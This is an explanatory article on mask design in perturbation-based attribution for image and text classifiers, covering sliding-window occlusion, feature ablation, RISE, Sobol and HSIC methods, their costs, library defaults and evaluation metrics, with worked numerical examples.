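# Mask design in perturbation attribution: sliding windows, interpolated low-resolution masks and coarse-to-fine search

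## What is a mask in perturbation attribution, and what has to be chosen?

Perturbation attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by hiding parts of the input, running the model again and recording how the output changes. The result is an attribution map, which scores each input location by how much it contributed to the output. The technique needs only inputs and outputs, so it applies to models whose internals are closed or unknown. Gradient-based methods, the main alternative, need access to the network because they trace the output back through it. Most of the research deals with image classifiers.

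Suppose a classifier assigns a probability of 0.80 to the class "goldfish" for a 224-by-224-pixel photograph of a goldfish. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, and the 0.80 probably depends on a small part of them. Covering the fish's head and rerunning the classifier might lower the probability to 0.30, while covering a corner of the tank might leave it at 0.79. Each run is one forward pass, the unit this literature uses to measure computation. The shape and size of the cover limit what the finished map can show, so a single cover as wide as the fish cannot separate the effect of the eye from that of the tail.

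### The masked input

A mask is an array with the same height and width as the photograph and a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. A value of 1 keeps the pixel, 0 replaces it, and anything between mixes the two. The replacement content is the fill. With m for the mask, x for the image and b for the fill, the input to the classifier is

masked image = m × x + (1 − m) × b

where × multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel of brightness 200 with a mask value of 0.25 and a fill of 120 becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 120 = 140.

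Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used this formula with two fills, an average colour and random noise. Their third option, a blur whose width varies from pixel to pixel with the mask, does not quite fit the formula. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, multiplied the image by the mask, which amounts to a fill of zero.

The name of a fill can mislead. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) made its attribution maps by adding faint Gaussian noise inside a small window and then clipping the normalised pixel values to the range 0 to 1. Most of the change comes from the clipping, which sets darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour, so the "noise" partly covers the image inside the window.

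A toy model in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows how much an explanation can depend on the fill. The model multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a path from the fill to the actual input. It splits the credit evenly between the two inputs when the fill is (0, 0), but gives all of it to the second when the fill is (1, 0). Both answers are valid, since they compare the input with different fills.

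The basic measurement for a mask that hides a region Q is the drop Δ(Q) = f(x) − f(x without Q), where f is the model's score for the class. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (Danese, Lombardi and Di Noia, 2026) uses this notation. A positive drop means the region supported the class, and a negative drop means hiding the region raised the score.

Researchers take f to be either a class's probability or its logit, the raw score before the network converts all its scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The choice can change the map. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) mapped the top three classes for a photograph of an elephant, all of them kinds of elephant. The raw-score maps looked alike because the same features identify every kind. The probability maps highlighted the ears, which distinguish one kind from another.

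### What a method's name bundles together

Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, divide perturbation attribution into five steps: segment the image, sample the segments to hide, perturb them, predict with the model, and attribute the changes to segments or pixels. Papers usually present a method as a single pipeline, which makes it hard to tell which step is responsible for the result. When Pihlgren and Främling recombined the steps, the choice of segments mattered more than the attribution formula. These steps involve six choices.

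Segmentation determines the kind of region and its size. On a 224-pixel image, a 7 by 7 grid gives square tiles 32 pixels wide. A superpixel algorithm can give roughly as many irregular patches that follow the image's colours. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* that fine regions can break up evidence that a coarser region would hold together, while coarse regions can merge object parts with background and redundant material.

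The sampling scheme determines how many regions to hide at once. With 49 tiles, one can hide a single tile each time, hide all but one, or hide each tile with probability one half and repeat the draw thousands of times. This choice matters most when evidence is redundant. If the photograph holds two goldfish and either is enough for the classifier, covering one leaves the classifier's score unchanged, so a method that hides one region at a time gives both fish an attribution near zero. Danese and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own search.

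The perturbation step determines how sharp the mask's edges are and what replaces the hidden pixels. At a hard edge, the mask jumps from 1 to 0 between neighbouring pixels. A soft edge passes through the values in between, so a pixel near the border of a tile is only partly hidden. With the usual preprocessing for these classifiers, a fill value of zero means the average colour of the training images rather than black, because the preprocessing shifts that average to zero. Pihlgren and Främling explain that hidden pixels in the RISE pipeline therefore fade to this average colour.

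Attributing turns the recorded scores into a map. Suppose an image has just two regions, A and B, and the classifier gives 0.90 with both visible, 0.30 with A hidden, 0.80 with B hidden and 0.10 with both hidden. One formula is the original score minus the average score when the region is hidden, which gives 0.70 for A and 0.45 for B. The RISE formula is the average score when the region is visible, which gives 0.85 for A and 0.60 for B. Both rank A above B, and Pihlgren and Främling note that the two formulas always agree on the order when the sample includes every combination of regions.

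Every pixel in a hard-edged tile gets that tile's score. If the tiles have soft edges, a pixel's score can instead be an average of several tiles' scores, weighted by how strongly each tile hid the pixel, so the map changes gradually from tile to tile.

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) divides the choices differently. It classifies 26 methods by how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they analyse, and how they summarise each feature's influence. This framework applies to much more than images, but it is too coarse for mask design. It gives sliding-window occlusion and RISE the same entries for removal (zeros) and behaviour (the prediction), and separates them only by summary. It also takes the features as given, so it doesn't cover the width of a window or the softness of an edge.

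### Why methods rarely hide single pixels

Masking one pixel at a time would seem to give the finest map, since a pixel is the smallest possible region, but it takes 50,176 forward passes for one small photograph, plus one for the original. The more interesting objection concerns what masking a single pixel means.

Pihlgren and Främling argue that the information in an image lies mostly in relationships between many pixels, so changing one is unlikely to do much. Zintgraf and colleagues had expected the same, but found that removing one pixel did have a measurable effect on AlexNet, an early image classifier. However, they could not make sense of the resulting pattern of positive and negative scores. This suggests that the problem with single pixels is less that they have no effect than that the effect is hard to interpret. Windows of about 10 by 10 pixels gave smoother maps that were easier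 to interpret, and very large windows gave blurry ones.

Hiding pixels one at a time and averaging their scores does not generally give the same map as hiding larger patches, because a network is nonlinear and the effect of removing a group is generally not the sum of the effects of removing its members. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered the same image with grey squares of several sizes, and the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large.

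Hiding many independently chosen pixels at once has other problems. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that slight changes in pixel values can greatly change a network's score, as in adversarial examples, where such changes fool a classifier. They also object to the number of possible masks, which is 2 to the power 50,176 for a 224 by 224 pixel image. A 7 by 7 grid has 2 to the power 49, or about 560 trillion. That is still too many to try, but a few thousand random masks provide far more information about 49 cells than about 50,176 pixels.

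### Three families of mask

The oldest family of methods fixes the regions in advance. A sliding window is a patch of constant size that moves across the image in steps of a fixed length, called the stride, and hides one place at a time. Feature ablation hides predefined groups of inputs, such as tiles or superpixels, one at a time.

Low-resolution masks start as a mask grid, a small array of values that the method enlarges to the size of the image. RISE draws a 7 by 7 grid of random zeros and ones and enlarges it by bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between grid values with distance-weighted averages of the four nearest. Fong and Vedaldi enlarge a 28 by 28 grid by a factor of eight. An optimiser adjusts the values in their grid over 300 iterations to find the smallest hidden area that makes the class score drop sharply.

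Coarse-to-fine methods test large regions first and subdivide only those that affect the output. Wavelet Find-and-Refine, by Danese and colleagues, cuts a large image into 16 squares and hides each in turn. It keeps the squares whose effect exceeds a quarter of the largest effect at that level, divides each into four, and repeats until the squares are about 8 pixels wide.

| Choice | Fixed window, *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* | Enlarged grid, Petsiuk and colleagues | Coarse-to-fine search, Danese and colleagues |
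|---|---|---|---|
| Regions and size | 5 by 5 pixel window, stride 1 | 7 by 7 grid stretched over the image | squares, from a sixteenth of the image area down to 8 pixels wide |
| Edges | hard | soft | hard |
| Fill | noise plus clipping, close to the mean colour for dark pixels | mean colour | block averages from a 16 by 16 grid |
| Hidden at once | one window | about half the grid | one square |
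| From scores to map | average drop over all windows that cover the pixel | average of the masks, weighted by the score each produced | drops in the squares around a pixel, with most weight on the smallest |

A coarse-to-fine search tests progressively smaller regions and uses earlier results to choose where to place them. RISE also starts from a coarse grid, but it isn't a coarse-to-fine search, because the grid stays at 7 by 7 from the first mask to the eight-thousandth and no result influences which mask comes next. Fong and Vedaldi's mask does change in response to the model's output, but its grid stays at 28 by 28. Enlarging a coarse mask adds no detail to it.

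Wavelet Find-and-Refine uses a search and random masks as separate parts. On large images, it first searches for small pieces of evidence, then uses 127 random masks made from 7 by 7 grids to rank whatever the search left unresolved. At 224 pixels, it uses only the random masks. These masks have hard edges even though they come from low-resolution grids, because Danese and colleagues round the interpolated values to 0 or 1.

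### How researchers score a map

Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced under those names, test an attribution map against the model. Deletion removes pixels in equal steps, starting with those of highest attribution, and records the class probability after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. Lower is better, because the probability should fall early if the map has found what the model relies on. For 224×224 images, Danese and colleagues remove 1% of the pixels (502) at a time, which gives a curve of 101 points.

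Suppose that under one map the goldfish probability is 0.80, 0.40, 0.20, 0.00 and 0.00 after 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels are removed. The area under each segment of the curve is its width, 0.25, times the average of its two endpoints, so the total area is 0.15 + 0.075 + 0.025 + 0 = 0.25. A worse map of the same photograph might give 0.80, 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.00, with an area of 0.50. The calculation uses only the order of the pixels, so doubling every score in the map doesn't change the area.

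Insertion instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, and a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues preferred a blurred start to a blank one because a sharp-edged patch on a blank canvas can resemble an object, as an oval patch might resemble a balloon. Pihlgren and Främling use Symmetric Relevance Gain, which is the area when the least influential pixels are removed first minus the area when the most influential are removed first.

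Two other common metrics compare the map with an outline or box that marks the object. In the pointing game, a map counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object, and the result is the share of hits over many images. The energy share, or energy-based pointing game, is the fraction of positive attribution that falls inside the object's box. If the positive scores in a map add up to 50 and those in the box add up to 30, the energy share is 0.60.

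The two can differ widely. On synthetic 512-pixel images with one known target, figures from Danese and colleagues imply that the top pixel of a RISE map hit the target about 98% of the time, but only about 1% of the positive attribution fell in the target's box. RISE scores are averages of the model's output over masks, so background pixels usually get positive scores too, and these add up over the background's large area.

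### Faithful, plausible and smooth

A faithful map reflects what the model's output depends on, while a plausible map looks right to a person, typically because it lies on the object. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises the car partly by the road, a faithful map marks the road, but the pointing game and the energy share both penalise this. Deletion and insertion are meant to measure faithfulness by changing the image and observing how the model responds. Gu and colleagues insist on such a test because a plausible heatmap is not enough. Pihlgren and Främling consider it unsettled whether a good score on such a test makes a map useful to people.

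Smoothness is how slowly a map changes from one location to the next, and one can measure it without running the model. A smooth map is easier to read, but it may be smooth only because the masks were. As an extreme case, Danese and colleagues included among their controls a soft blob in the middle of the picture that does not depend on the classifier. On ImageNet photographs with the ResNet-50 network, the blob had an insertion score of 0.576, against 0.352 for a random map, presumably because photographers tend to centre their subjects. On deletion, where lower is better, the blob did worse than the random map, scoring 0.194 against 0.152.

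## How do sliding windows and feature ablation produce a map?

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether an image classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on the surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the classifier's output at every position. The probability of the correct class dropped sharply when the square covered the object, which they took as evidence that the classifier was locating it. Most software calls this original sliding-window method occlusion or occlusion sensitivity.

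### Hide, score, subtract, move

The goldfish photograph is 224 pixels on a side, and its predicted goldfish probability is 0.80. With a grey square 64 pixels wide, the method works as follows.

1. Hide the top-left corner of the photograph under the square.
2. Score the result by running the classifier again. Say the probability is now 0.79.
3. Subtract the new score from the original, which gives a drop of 0.01.
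4. Move the square 8 pixels to the right and repeat. After reaching the right-hand edge, go back to the left-hand side, 8 pixels further down.

When the square covers the fish's head, the probability falls by 0.50 to 0.30. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes the same fixed-step sweep and mentions a variant by Zhou and colleagues, who filled the patch with random pixel values instead of grey.

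Zeiler and Fergus plotted the probability itself, without the subtraction, so low values mark the important places. Selvaraju and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, stored the difference, so high values do. Both maps contain the same information, because subtracting every score from the same 0.80 only reverses the order, but readers need to know which kind they are looking at.

The same runs can also map the most probable class at each position. For a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, that class was "Pomeranian" at most positions, but "tennis ball" when the square hid the dog's face and left the ball visible. The classifier also confused an Afghan hound with an ice lolly, which *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) treats as a reason to investigate further.

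Zeiler and Fergus also recorded activity deep inside the network. On a photograph of a car, the most active feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. So a strong internal response doesn't guarantee that the output depends on it.

### How many forward passes it takes

For a square image of side H, a window of width w and a stride of s, the number of positions is

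((H − w)/s + 1)²

The term in the outer brackets is the number of window positions along one side. With H = 224, w = 64 and s = 8, it is 160/8 + 1 = 21, so the full grid takes 21² = 441 passes. The original photograph needs one more.

| Window width | Stride | Positions per side | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 8 | 21 | 441 |
| 64 | 4 | 41 | 1,681 |
| 16 | 8 | 27 | 729 |
| 16 | 1 | 209 | 43,681 |
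| 32 | 32 | 7 | 49 |

Halving the stride roughly quadruples the number of model evaluations. The window's width has much less effect, though at a given stride a larger window needs slightly fewer evaluations because it fits in fewer positions. Most libraries can process many masked copies in one batch, which saves time on a graphics card but doesn't change the number of evaluations.

The formula assumes that the stride divides H − w exactly, but often it doesn't. The defaults in xaitk-saliency's *SlidingWindowStack* are a 50-pixel window and a stride of 20, which on a 224-pixel image give (224 − 50)/20 = 8.7. Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch models, rounds up. It would use 100 positions here, and the last window in each row would extend past the image's edge and cover only 44 pixels of the image's width. MindSpore, a deep-learning framework from Huawei, rounds down, which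 gives 81 positions and leaves a 14-pixel strip along two sides of the image that no window hides.

### From window scores to pixel scores

A sweep with 441 window positions yields 441 values, but the map requires one for each of its 50,176 pixels. One solution is to place each drop at the centre of its window and interpolate between the centres. The other is to give each pixel the average drop over all the windows that covered it.

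If a classifier relies only on pixel 6 in a single row of pixels, a three-pixel window that moves one pixel at a time lowers the score, say by 0.6, whenever it covers pixel 6. Recording each drop at the window's centre gives 0.6 to pixels 5, 6 and 7 and zero to the rest. Giving each pixel the average drop across all the windows that cover it assigns 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 to pixels 4 to 8. Pixel 4 gets 0.2, for example, because only one of the three windows that cover it also covers pixel 6. Averaging puts the peak at pixel 6 but spreads credit over five pixels instead of three.

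The two rules also behave differently at the border. The centre of a 64-pixel window cannot be closer than 32 pixels to the edge unless the window extends past it, so Selvaraju and colleagues padded their images with zeros to get a full-size map. Averaging covers the border without padding, but uses fewer windows there. At a stride of 8, a pixel in the middle of the image lies under 64 windows, while the corner pixel lies under one.

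Three widely used libraries handle this step in different ways: Captum, Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity*, and MONAI, which is a library for medical imaging.

| Library | Default window and stride | What the map contains | How scores reach pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captum | user sets the window; stride 1 | drop in output | average over all windows covering the pixel |
| Xplique | 3 and 3 | drop in output | no overlap at the default settings |
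| MONAI, older version | 15 and 1 | output itself | written at the centre, then linear interpolation |
| MONAI, current version | 16 and 12 | output itself | weighted average over all windows covering the pixel |

Xplique's documentation doesn't specify how the library combines overlapping patches, such as those in its example with a 10-pixel patch and a stride of 2. Captum does not run if the stride is larger than the window, because some pixels would then never be hidden.

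MONAI has changed the most. An early version returned the original probability minus the occluded one, so high values marked important regions. Later versions return the occluded output itself, so low values mark them. A user who upgrades but keeps the old colour scale could therefore read the map backwards. The current version weights its average towards the middle of each window because the default window has soft edges and hides the middle most completely.

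MONAI's current defaults also need fewer passes, about 360 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. By default, the older code hid one colour channel at a time with a stride of 1, which took 150,528 passes.

In the current MONAI code, the number of colour channels in the image, rather than the number of classes, determines how raw scores are converted to probabilities. A grey-scale scan has one channel, so each class gets a separate probability, and these need not sum to 1. Hiding evidence for one diagnosis then doesn't automatically raise the probability of another.

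In any library, the stride limits the detail in an averaged map. With a 64 by 64 pixel window and a stride of 8, the pixels in each 8 by 8 block lie under the same windows, so they get the same average. A smaller stride makes these blocks smaller, but every number in the average still comes from hiding a 64 by 64 square.

### Feature ablation

Feature ablation replaces the moving window with a fixed list of groups, so it needs one pass per group plus one for the original image. If the groups are the tiles of a 7 by 7 grid on the goldfish photograph, the calculation is the same as for a sliding window with width and stride both equal to 32, which is why the table above lists 49 passes. Captum's code builds occlusion on top of feature ablation, treating each window position as a group that may overlap others.

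Superpixels are the usual alternative to tiles. SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts with regularly spaced centres and assigns each pixel to the nearby centre that is closest in colour and position. It then moves each centre to the average of its pixels and repeats. One setting controls how much position counts relative to colour. A high value makes the superpixels close to squares, while a low value lets them follow the outlines in the photograph.

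A group can also be an entire object. Captum's *Resnet TorchVision Ablation* tutorial explains a "wine bottle" prediction with groups from a segmentation of the photograph, which labels each pixel as background, bottle, TV monitor or void. Four groups need only five passes. The segmentation stores the labels as 0, 5, 20 and 255, so the tutorial renumbers them from 0 to 3. Captum would otherwise treat them as 256 groups, nearly all of them empty.

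The map is constant within each group because each group is measured only once. Captum's *Feature Ablation* documentation states that every input in a group gets the full change in output. If a superpixel contains the fish's eye and part of its cheek, no run hides one without the other, so their separate effects cannot be determined.

This makes a superpixel map easy to over-interpret. Its borders may trace the fish precisely, but they come from the segmentation algorithm, which runs without the classifier, so the outline would be just as sharp if the classifier had used only the eye.

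Groups of unequal size cause another problem, which equal tiles avoid. Suppose hiding a background of 30,000 pixels lowers the score by 0.40, and hiding a fish head of 900 pixels lowers it by 0.35. Every background pixel then ranks above every pixel of the head, although the head has far more effect for its size. Dividing each drop by the number of pixels in the group would reverse the ranking, but it would assume that the effect is spread evenly over the group.

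### When the window doesn't fit the evidence

Suppose the goldfish fills a box 96 pixels long and 48 high, and the classifier recognises it from its overall shape and colour. A 16-pixel window hides less than 6% of the box at a time. The classifier can probably still recognise the fish from the rest, so the drop in its score is close to zero everywhere, even though the prediction depends on the fish. The map then shows only small fluctuations, some of them caused by the window's own edges. A 64-pixel window can hide two-thirds of the box at once, which is much more likely to change the answer. But even this larger window would not reveal the fish's importance if a second goldfish elsewhere in the image were enough for the classifier.

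Suppose the classifier relies on the fish's eye, which is 8 pixels wide and lines up with the stride. With a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8, 64 of the 441 positions cover the eye completely, and all 64 give the same drop. Placing each drop at its window's centre produces a square about 64 pixels wide. If two separate clues lie within 64 pixels of each other, their squares overlap and may merge.

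A window that is too large produces a strong blob in roughly the right place. One that is too small can produce a faint, speckled map, as if the classifier had no clear basis for its answer. This is arguably the worse error because nothing in the map shows that the window is the cause.

### How people choose a size

Researchers mostly choose the window size by eye or by argument. Selvaraju and colleagues compared windows of 10, 15, 25, 35, 45 and 90 pixels on maps for the class "tiger cat" and preferred 35 as a compromise between sharpness and a smooth appearance. Judging maps by their appearance doesn't test whether the 35-pixel map reflects the classifier better than the others.

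Software defaults for patch width offer little guidance, since they range from 3 pixels in Xplique to 50 in xaitk-saliency, a nearly 280-fold difference in area. Xplique warns that very small patches and strides on a large image can require an enormous number of runs, while very large ones may not be accurate enough.

The same trade-off appears outside natural images. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) studied a network that classifies electroencephalograms, recordings of electrical activity at the scalp, as coming from people with depression or from healthy controls. Each input was two seconds of recording, with 400 samples in each of 19 channels. Their window covered 50 samples of one channel, a quarter of a second, and moved 25 samples at a time, giving 15 positions per channel and 285 per input. They replaced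 the covered samples with zero, which after their normalisation is about the channel's average in the training data.

They argued that a much longer window could obscure local patterns and a much shorter one might not disturb patterns spread over time. They overlapped the windows by half to reduce abrupt jumps between neighbours. This reasoning is sensible, but they ran only one window size, so the study cannot show how much the results depend on it. They then averaged the absolute scores over time to get one importance value per channel, which discards most of the timing detail the windows provided. An earlier attempt to interpret attributions over time had given unstable patterns.

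Innani, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed methods for explaining models that analyse digitised tissue slides in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*. They warn that large masks can remove several features at once and that small ones can amplify noise and give unstable estimates. They advise testing several sizes and replacing the masked tissue with something biologically plausible, such as a blurred copy, because a block of solid colour doesn't look like real tissue.

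Slides can exceed a billion pixels, so following that advice takes a lot of computation. A 64-pixel window with a stride of 8 has almost 25 million positions on a slide 40,000 pixels square, and Innani and colleagues consider occlusion feasible only for selected parts of a slide. Testing several sizes takes far less computation on an ordinary photograph. On the goldfish, windows of 64, 32 and 16 pixels, each with a stride of half its width, need 36 + 169 + 729 = 934 passes. If a location stands out at all three sizes, its importance is unlikely to be an artifact of the window size.

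### Text

Occlusion also works on language models, but its units are discrete. Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, can hide tokens (the words or word fragments a model takes as input), whole words or whole sentences, and hides words by default. Choosing the unit raises the same problem as choosing a window size. In "the plot was not very good", hiding "not" may reverse a model's sentiment prediction, while hiding the whole sentence shows only that the sentence mattered. A window can still slide over several neighbouring words, but its edges cannot fade as they can in an image, because no word lies halfway between "not" and a blank. One could average the vectors that represent the two inside the model, but the result may not correspond to any word, and it is unclear what the model's response to it would explain. Enlarging a coarse mask by interpolation therefore has no clear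 meaning for text, and feature ablation over words or sentences is the more natural design.

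## How do low-resolution masks with interpolation work?

On images, where partial hiding does make sense, RISE covers the photograph with soft-edged random patches and repeats the measurement thousands of times.

### RISE step by step

On the 224-pixel goldfish photograph, one round of RISE goes as follows.

1. Draw a 7 by 7 grid and set each of its 49 values to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation. Neighbouring grid values end up about 37 pixels apart, and a pixel midway between values of 1, 1, 1 and 0 gets 0.75.
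3. Crop a 224 by 224 piece from the result, starting at a random point up to 32 pixels from the top and left edges.
4. Multiply the photograph by this mask and run the classifier to get a goldfish score.

After all the rounds, RISE averages the masks, weighting each by its score. A mask that left the fish visible gets a high score, so it adds a lot to the map wherever its values were close to 1. The random crop shifts the patches in each mask, which lets the map vary over distances shorter than the width of a patch. Without the crop, every map would be a blend of the same 49 patches in the same places.

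Petsiuk and colleagues chose the number of masks by trial, using 4,000 for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet-50. Running 8,000 masks takes about 18 times as many passes as sliding a 64-pixel window at a stride of 8, which takes 441.

For a pixel u and N masks, the estimator is

S(u) = [f(x × m₁) · m₁(u) + … + f(x × m_N) · m_N(u)] / (E[m] × N)

where E[m] is the average mask value, here 0.5. Suppose four masks have values of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0 at one pixel, and the classifier's scores are 0.80, 0.60, 0.20 and 0.10. The sum is 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.05 + 0 = 1.30, and dividing by 0.5 × 4 gives 0.65. The plain average of the four scores is only 0.425, so the classifier did better when this pixel was more visible.

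### A derivation for masks that RISE does not use

Petsiuk and colleagues define a pixel's importance as the expected score over all masks that keep it, E[f(x × m) | m(u) = 1]. If every mask value is 0 or 1, multiplying each score by m(u) before summing sets the scores of masks that hide the pixel to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing the sum by the probability of keeping the pixel gives the average over the remaining masks. Random sampling replaces the sum over all possible masks.

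Interpolation gives RISE's masks values between 0 and 1, so they don't meet this condition. A pixel between four grid values has a mask value of exactly 1 only if all four are 1, which happens in one mask out of 16. Of 8,000 masks, about 500 show the pixel at full strength, 500 hide it completely and 7,000 dim it.

*Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that the RISE estimator equals the mean score over masks that include the pixel only if the enlargement is ignored. With the enlarged masks, it is a weighted mean in which a mask value of 0.25 counts a quarter as much as a value of 1. This can still rank pixels sensibly, but a RISE value of 0.65 does not mean that the goldfish probability averages 0.65 when the pixel is visible.

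Petsiuk and colleagues prefer small grids because these reduce adversarial effects and the number of possible masks. They used 7 by 7 grids throughout, so they did not test either reason by varying the grid size. Later work on object detectors, described below, supports the second reason, since finer grids gave speckled maps with the same number of masks.

### Hiding many regions or one

Random masks can reveal evidence that one-at-a-time occlusion misses. Suppose a photograph contains two objects, A and B, and a mask either keeps or hides each one completely, with equal probability. The classifier's score is 1 or 0. In one version, either object is enough for a score of 1, and in the other, both must be visible.

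| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop when only A is hidden | 0 | 1 |
| Mean score over all four combinations | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Mean score when A is kept | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mean when A is kept, minus overall mean | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The same figures apply to B. When either object is enough for the classifier, hiding one leaves the score unchanged, so occlusion assigns zero to both, as in the earlier case of two goldfish. When the classifier needs both, hiding either one lowers the score by the full 1, so the two drops add up to 2 although the score can only fall by 1.

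Random masking scores A and B above the background in both versions, because a background pixel gets the overall mean. But the margin is 0.25 both times, so you can't tell from the contrast in the map whether the objects are substitutes or partners. Occlusion distinguishes the two cases here, and running both methods would give more information than either alone.

The example also assumes that a mask often hides a whole object. If each of two goldfish filled six grid cells, only about two in 8,000 masks (one in 4,096) would set all twelve cells to zero. The classifier might fail well before both fish are completely hidden, but for large objects RISE mostly measures the effect of hiding parts of them.

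### Sobol attribution

In *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) kept the small grid but replaced the average with a measure of variance. They took Sobol indices from the study of physical and economic models, where researchers use them to find which inputs account for most of the variation in an output.

A cell's first-order index is the share of the variance in the score that the cell explains by itself. Its total index also includes its interactions with other cells. When either A or B is enough, the four equally likely scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a variance of 0.1875. Changing A has no effect when B is visible, so the variance from A is 0, but when B is hidden it moves the score between 0 and 1, a variance of 0.25. These average 0.125, so A's total index is 0.125 / 0.1875, or two-thirds. Its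 first-order index is one-third, and the other third comes from its interaction with B. The figures are the same when the classifier needs both objects, so these indices cannot distinguish the two cases either.

To estimate the total index, the method draws N masks, A₁ to A_N, and another N masks, B₁ to B_N. For each cell i, it makes a third set, C₁ to C_N, by copying the A masks and replacing only cell i with its value from the matching B mask. The estimate is

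total index of cell i = [sum over j of (f(A_j) − f(C_j))²] / (2N × V)

where f(A_j) is the classifier's score with mask A_j, and V is the variance of the scores under the A masks. Each comparison changes one cell, as occlusion does, but starts from a partly hidden photograph instead of a complete one. This is how it detects A in the cases where B happens to be hidden.

Their grids are 11 by 11, with values anywhere between 0 and 1. The method takes these values from a Sobol sequence, a quasi-random series of points that covers the range more evenly than independent random draws. Scoring the two original sets of N masks and the 121 modified sets takes N × (121 + 2) passes, which is 3,936 for N = 32. The published code for the total index never uses the scores of the B masks, so a user who wants only that index could skip 32 of those passes.

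Fel and colleagues enlarge each mask by nearest-neighbour interpolation, which gives every pixel the value of the closest grid cell. The classifier's input is therefore divided into sharp-edged tiles about 20 pixels wide, each dimmed by a different amount. They use bilinear interpolation only at the end, to enlarge the 11 by 11 grid of indices into a map.

A comparison on 2,000 ImageNet photographs tested whether interactions matter in practice. With ResNet50V2, maps made from the total index had a deletion score of 0.121 and maps made from the first-order index had 0.170, where lower is better. The total index also did better on three other networks. Some of this gap may be sampling error. For a cell that has no effect, the total estimate is exactly zero, while the first-order estimate is the difference between two noisy variances and is usually not zero.

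They also tried fewer passes and got deletion scores of 0.151 with 492 and 0.123 with 1,968, so by this measure the second half of the default 3,936 passes adds almost nothing.

The squares in the estimator remove the sign, so a region that lowers the goldfish score can rank as high as one that raises it. RISE, by contrast, gives low values to regions that lower the score. Fel and colleagues offer a signed version that multiplies each cell's total index by the sign of the score drop when that cell is occluded. This helps when a photograph contains several kinds of object, but it can share a weakness of occlusion. If either goldfish alone is enough to keep the score high, hiding one produces no drop, so the sign is zero or depends on a tiny fluctuation.

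Hiding about half of the input can also remove too much. Fel and colleagues adapted their Sobol method to film reviews by deleting words whose mask value was 0.5 or less. To test the resulting word rankings, they removed up to 20 words per text in order of importance and measured the effect on a BERT sentiment classifier. One-word occlusion scored 0.531 (lower is better), compared with 0.598 for the signed version of the Sobol method and 0.662 for the unsigned version. They attributed the Sobol method's worse scores to masks that often removed critical words. With a threshold of 0.05, which deletes far fewer words, the Sobol method scored 0.527.

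### HSIC attribution

*Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) went back to 7 by 7 grids of zeros and ones and reduced the number of passes further. It uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) to measure the statistical dependence between the score and whether each cell is visible. If the two are independent, the cell is unimportant.

The estimate for one cell compares every pair of runs. One table, K, has an entry of ½ for two runs that treat the cell alike and −½ for two that treat it differently. Another table, L, has entries near 1 for runs with similar scores and near 0 for runs with very different scores. With n runs, the estimate is

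HSIC = trace(K H L H) / (n − 1)²

where H is a matrix that subtracts the row and column averages. In effect, the formula multiplies the matching entries of the two centred tables and adds them up. The result is large if runs that agree on the cell also tend to agree on the score. If the cell makes no difference, the positive and negative products roughly cancel.

HSIC uses all n runs to estimate the importance of every cell, whereas the Sobol method needs a separate set of masks for each cell. Novello and colleagues calculate that Sobol indices need n × (d + 2) runs, where d is the number of cells, to reach the same order of error as HSIC does with n. For 49 cells, that is 51 times as many runs. RISE also reuses every run for every cell, so this reuse doesn't explain any advantage HSIC may have over RISE.

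Part of that advantage probably comes from the centring. If the classifier gave a score of 0.60 for every mask, HSIC would be exactly zero everywhere, while RISE would still give slightly higher values to pixels that the random masks happened to keep more often. Novello and colleagues also use Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the samples evenly over each cell's range.

They report an efficient version with 764 passes and an accurate one with 1,536. On ResNet-50, the efficient version took 0.96 seconds per image, compared with 5.25 for Sobol and 8.43 for RISE on the same graphics card.

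| | RISE | Sobol attribution | HSIC attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 7 by 7 | 11 by 11 | 7 by 7 |
| Grid values | 0 or 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Sampling | independent draws | Sobol sequence | Latin hypercube |
| Enlargement of the masks | bilinear, then a random crop | nearest neighbour | nearest neighbour |
| Enlargement of the finished grid | none | bilinear | bilinear |
| Quantity in the map | weighted mean score | share of variance, with interactions | dependence between cell and score |
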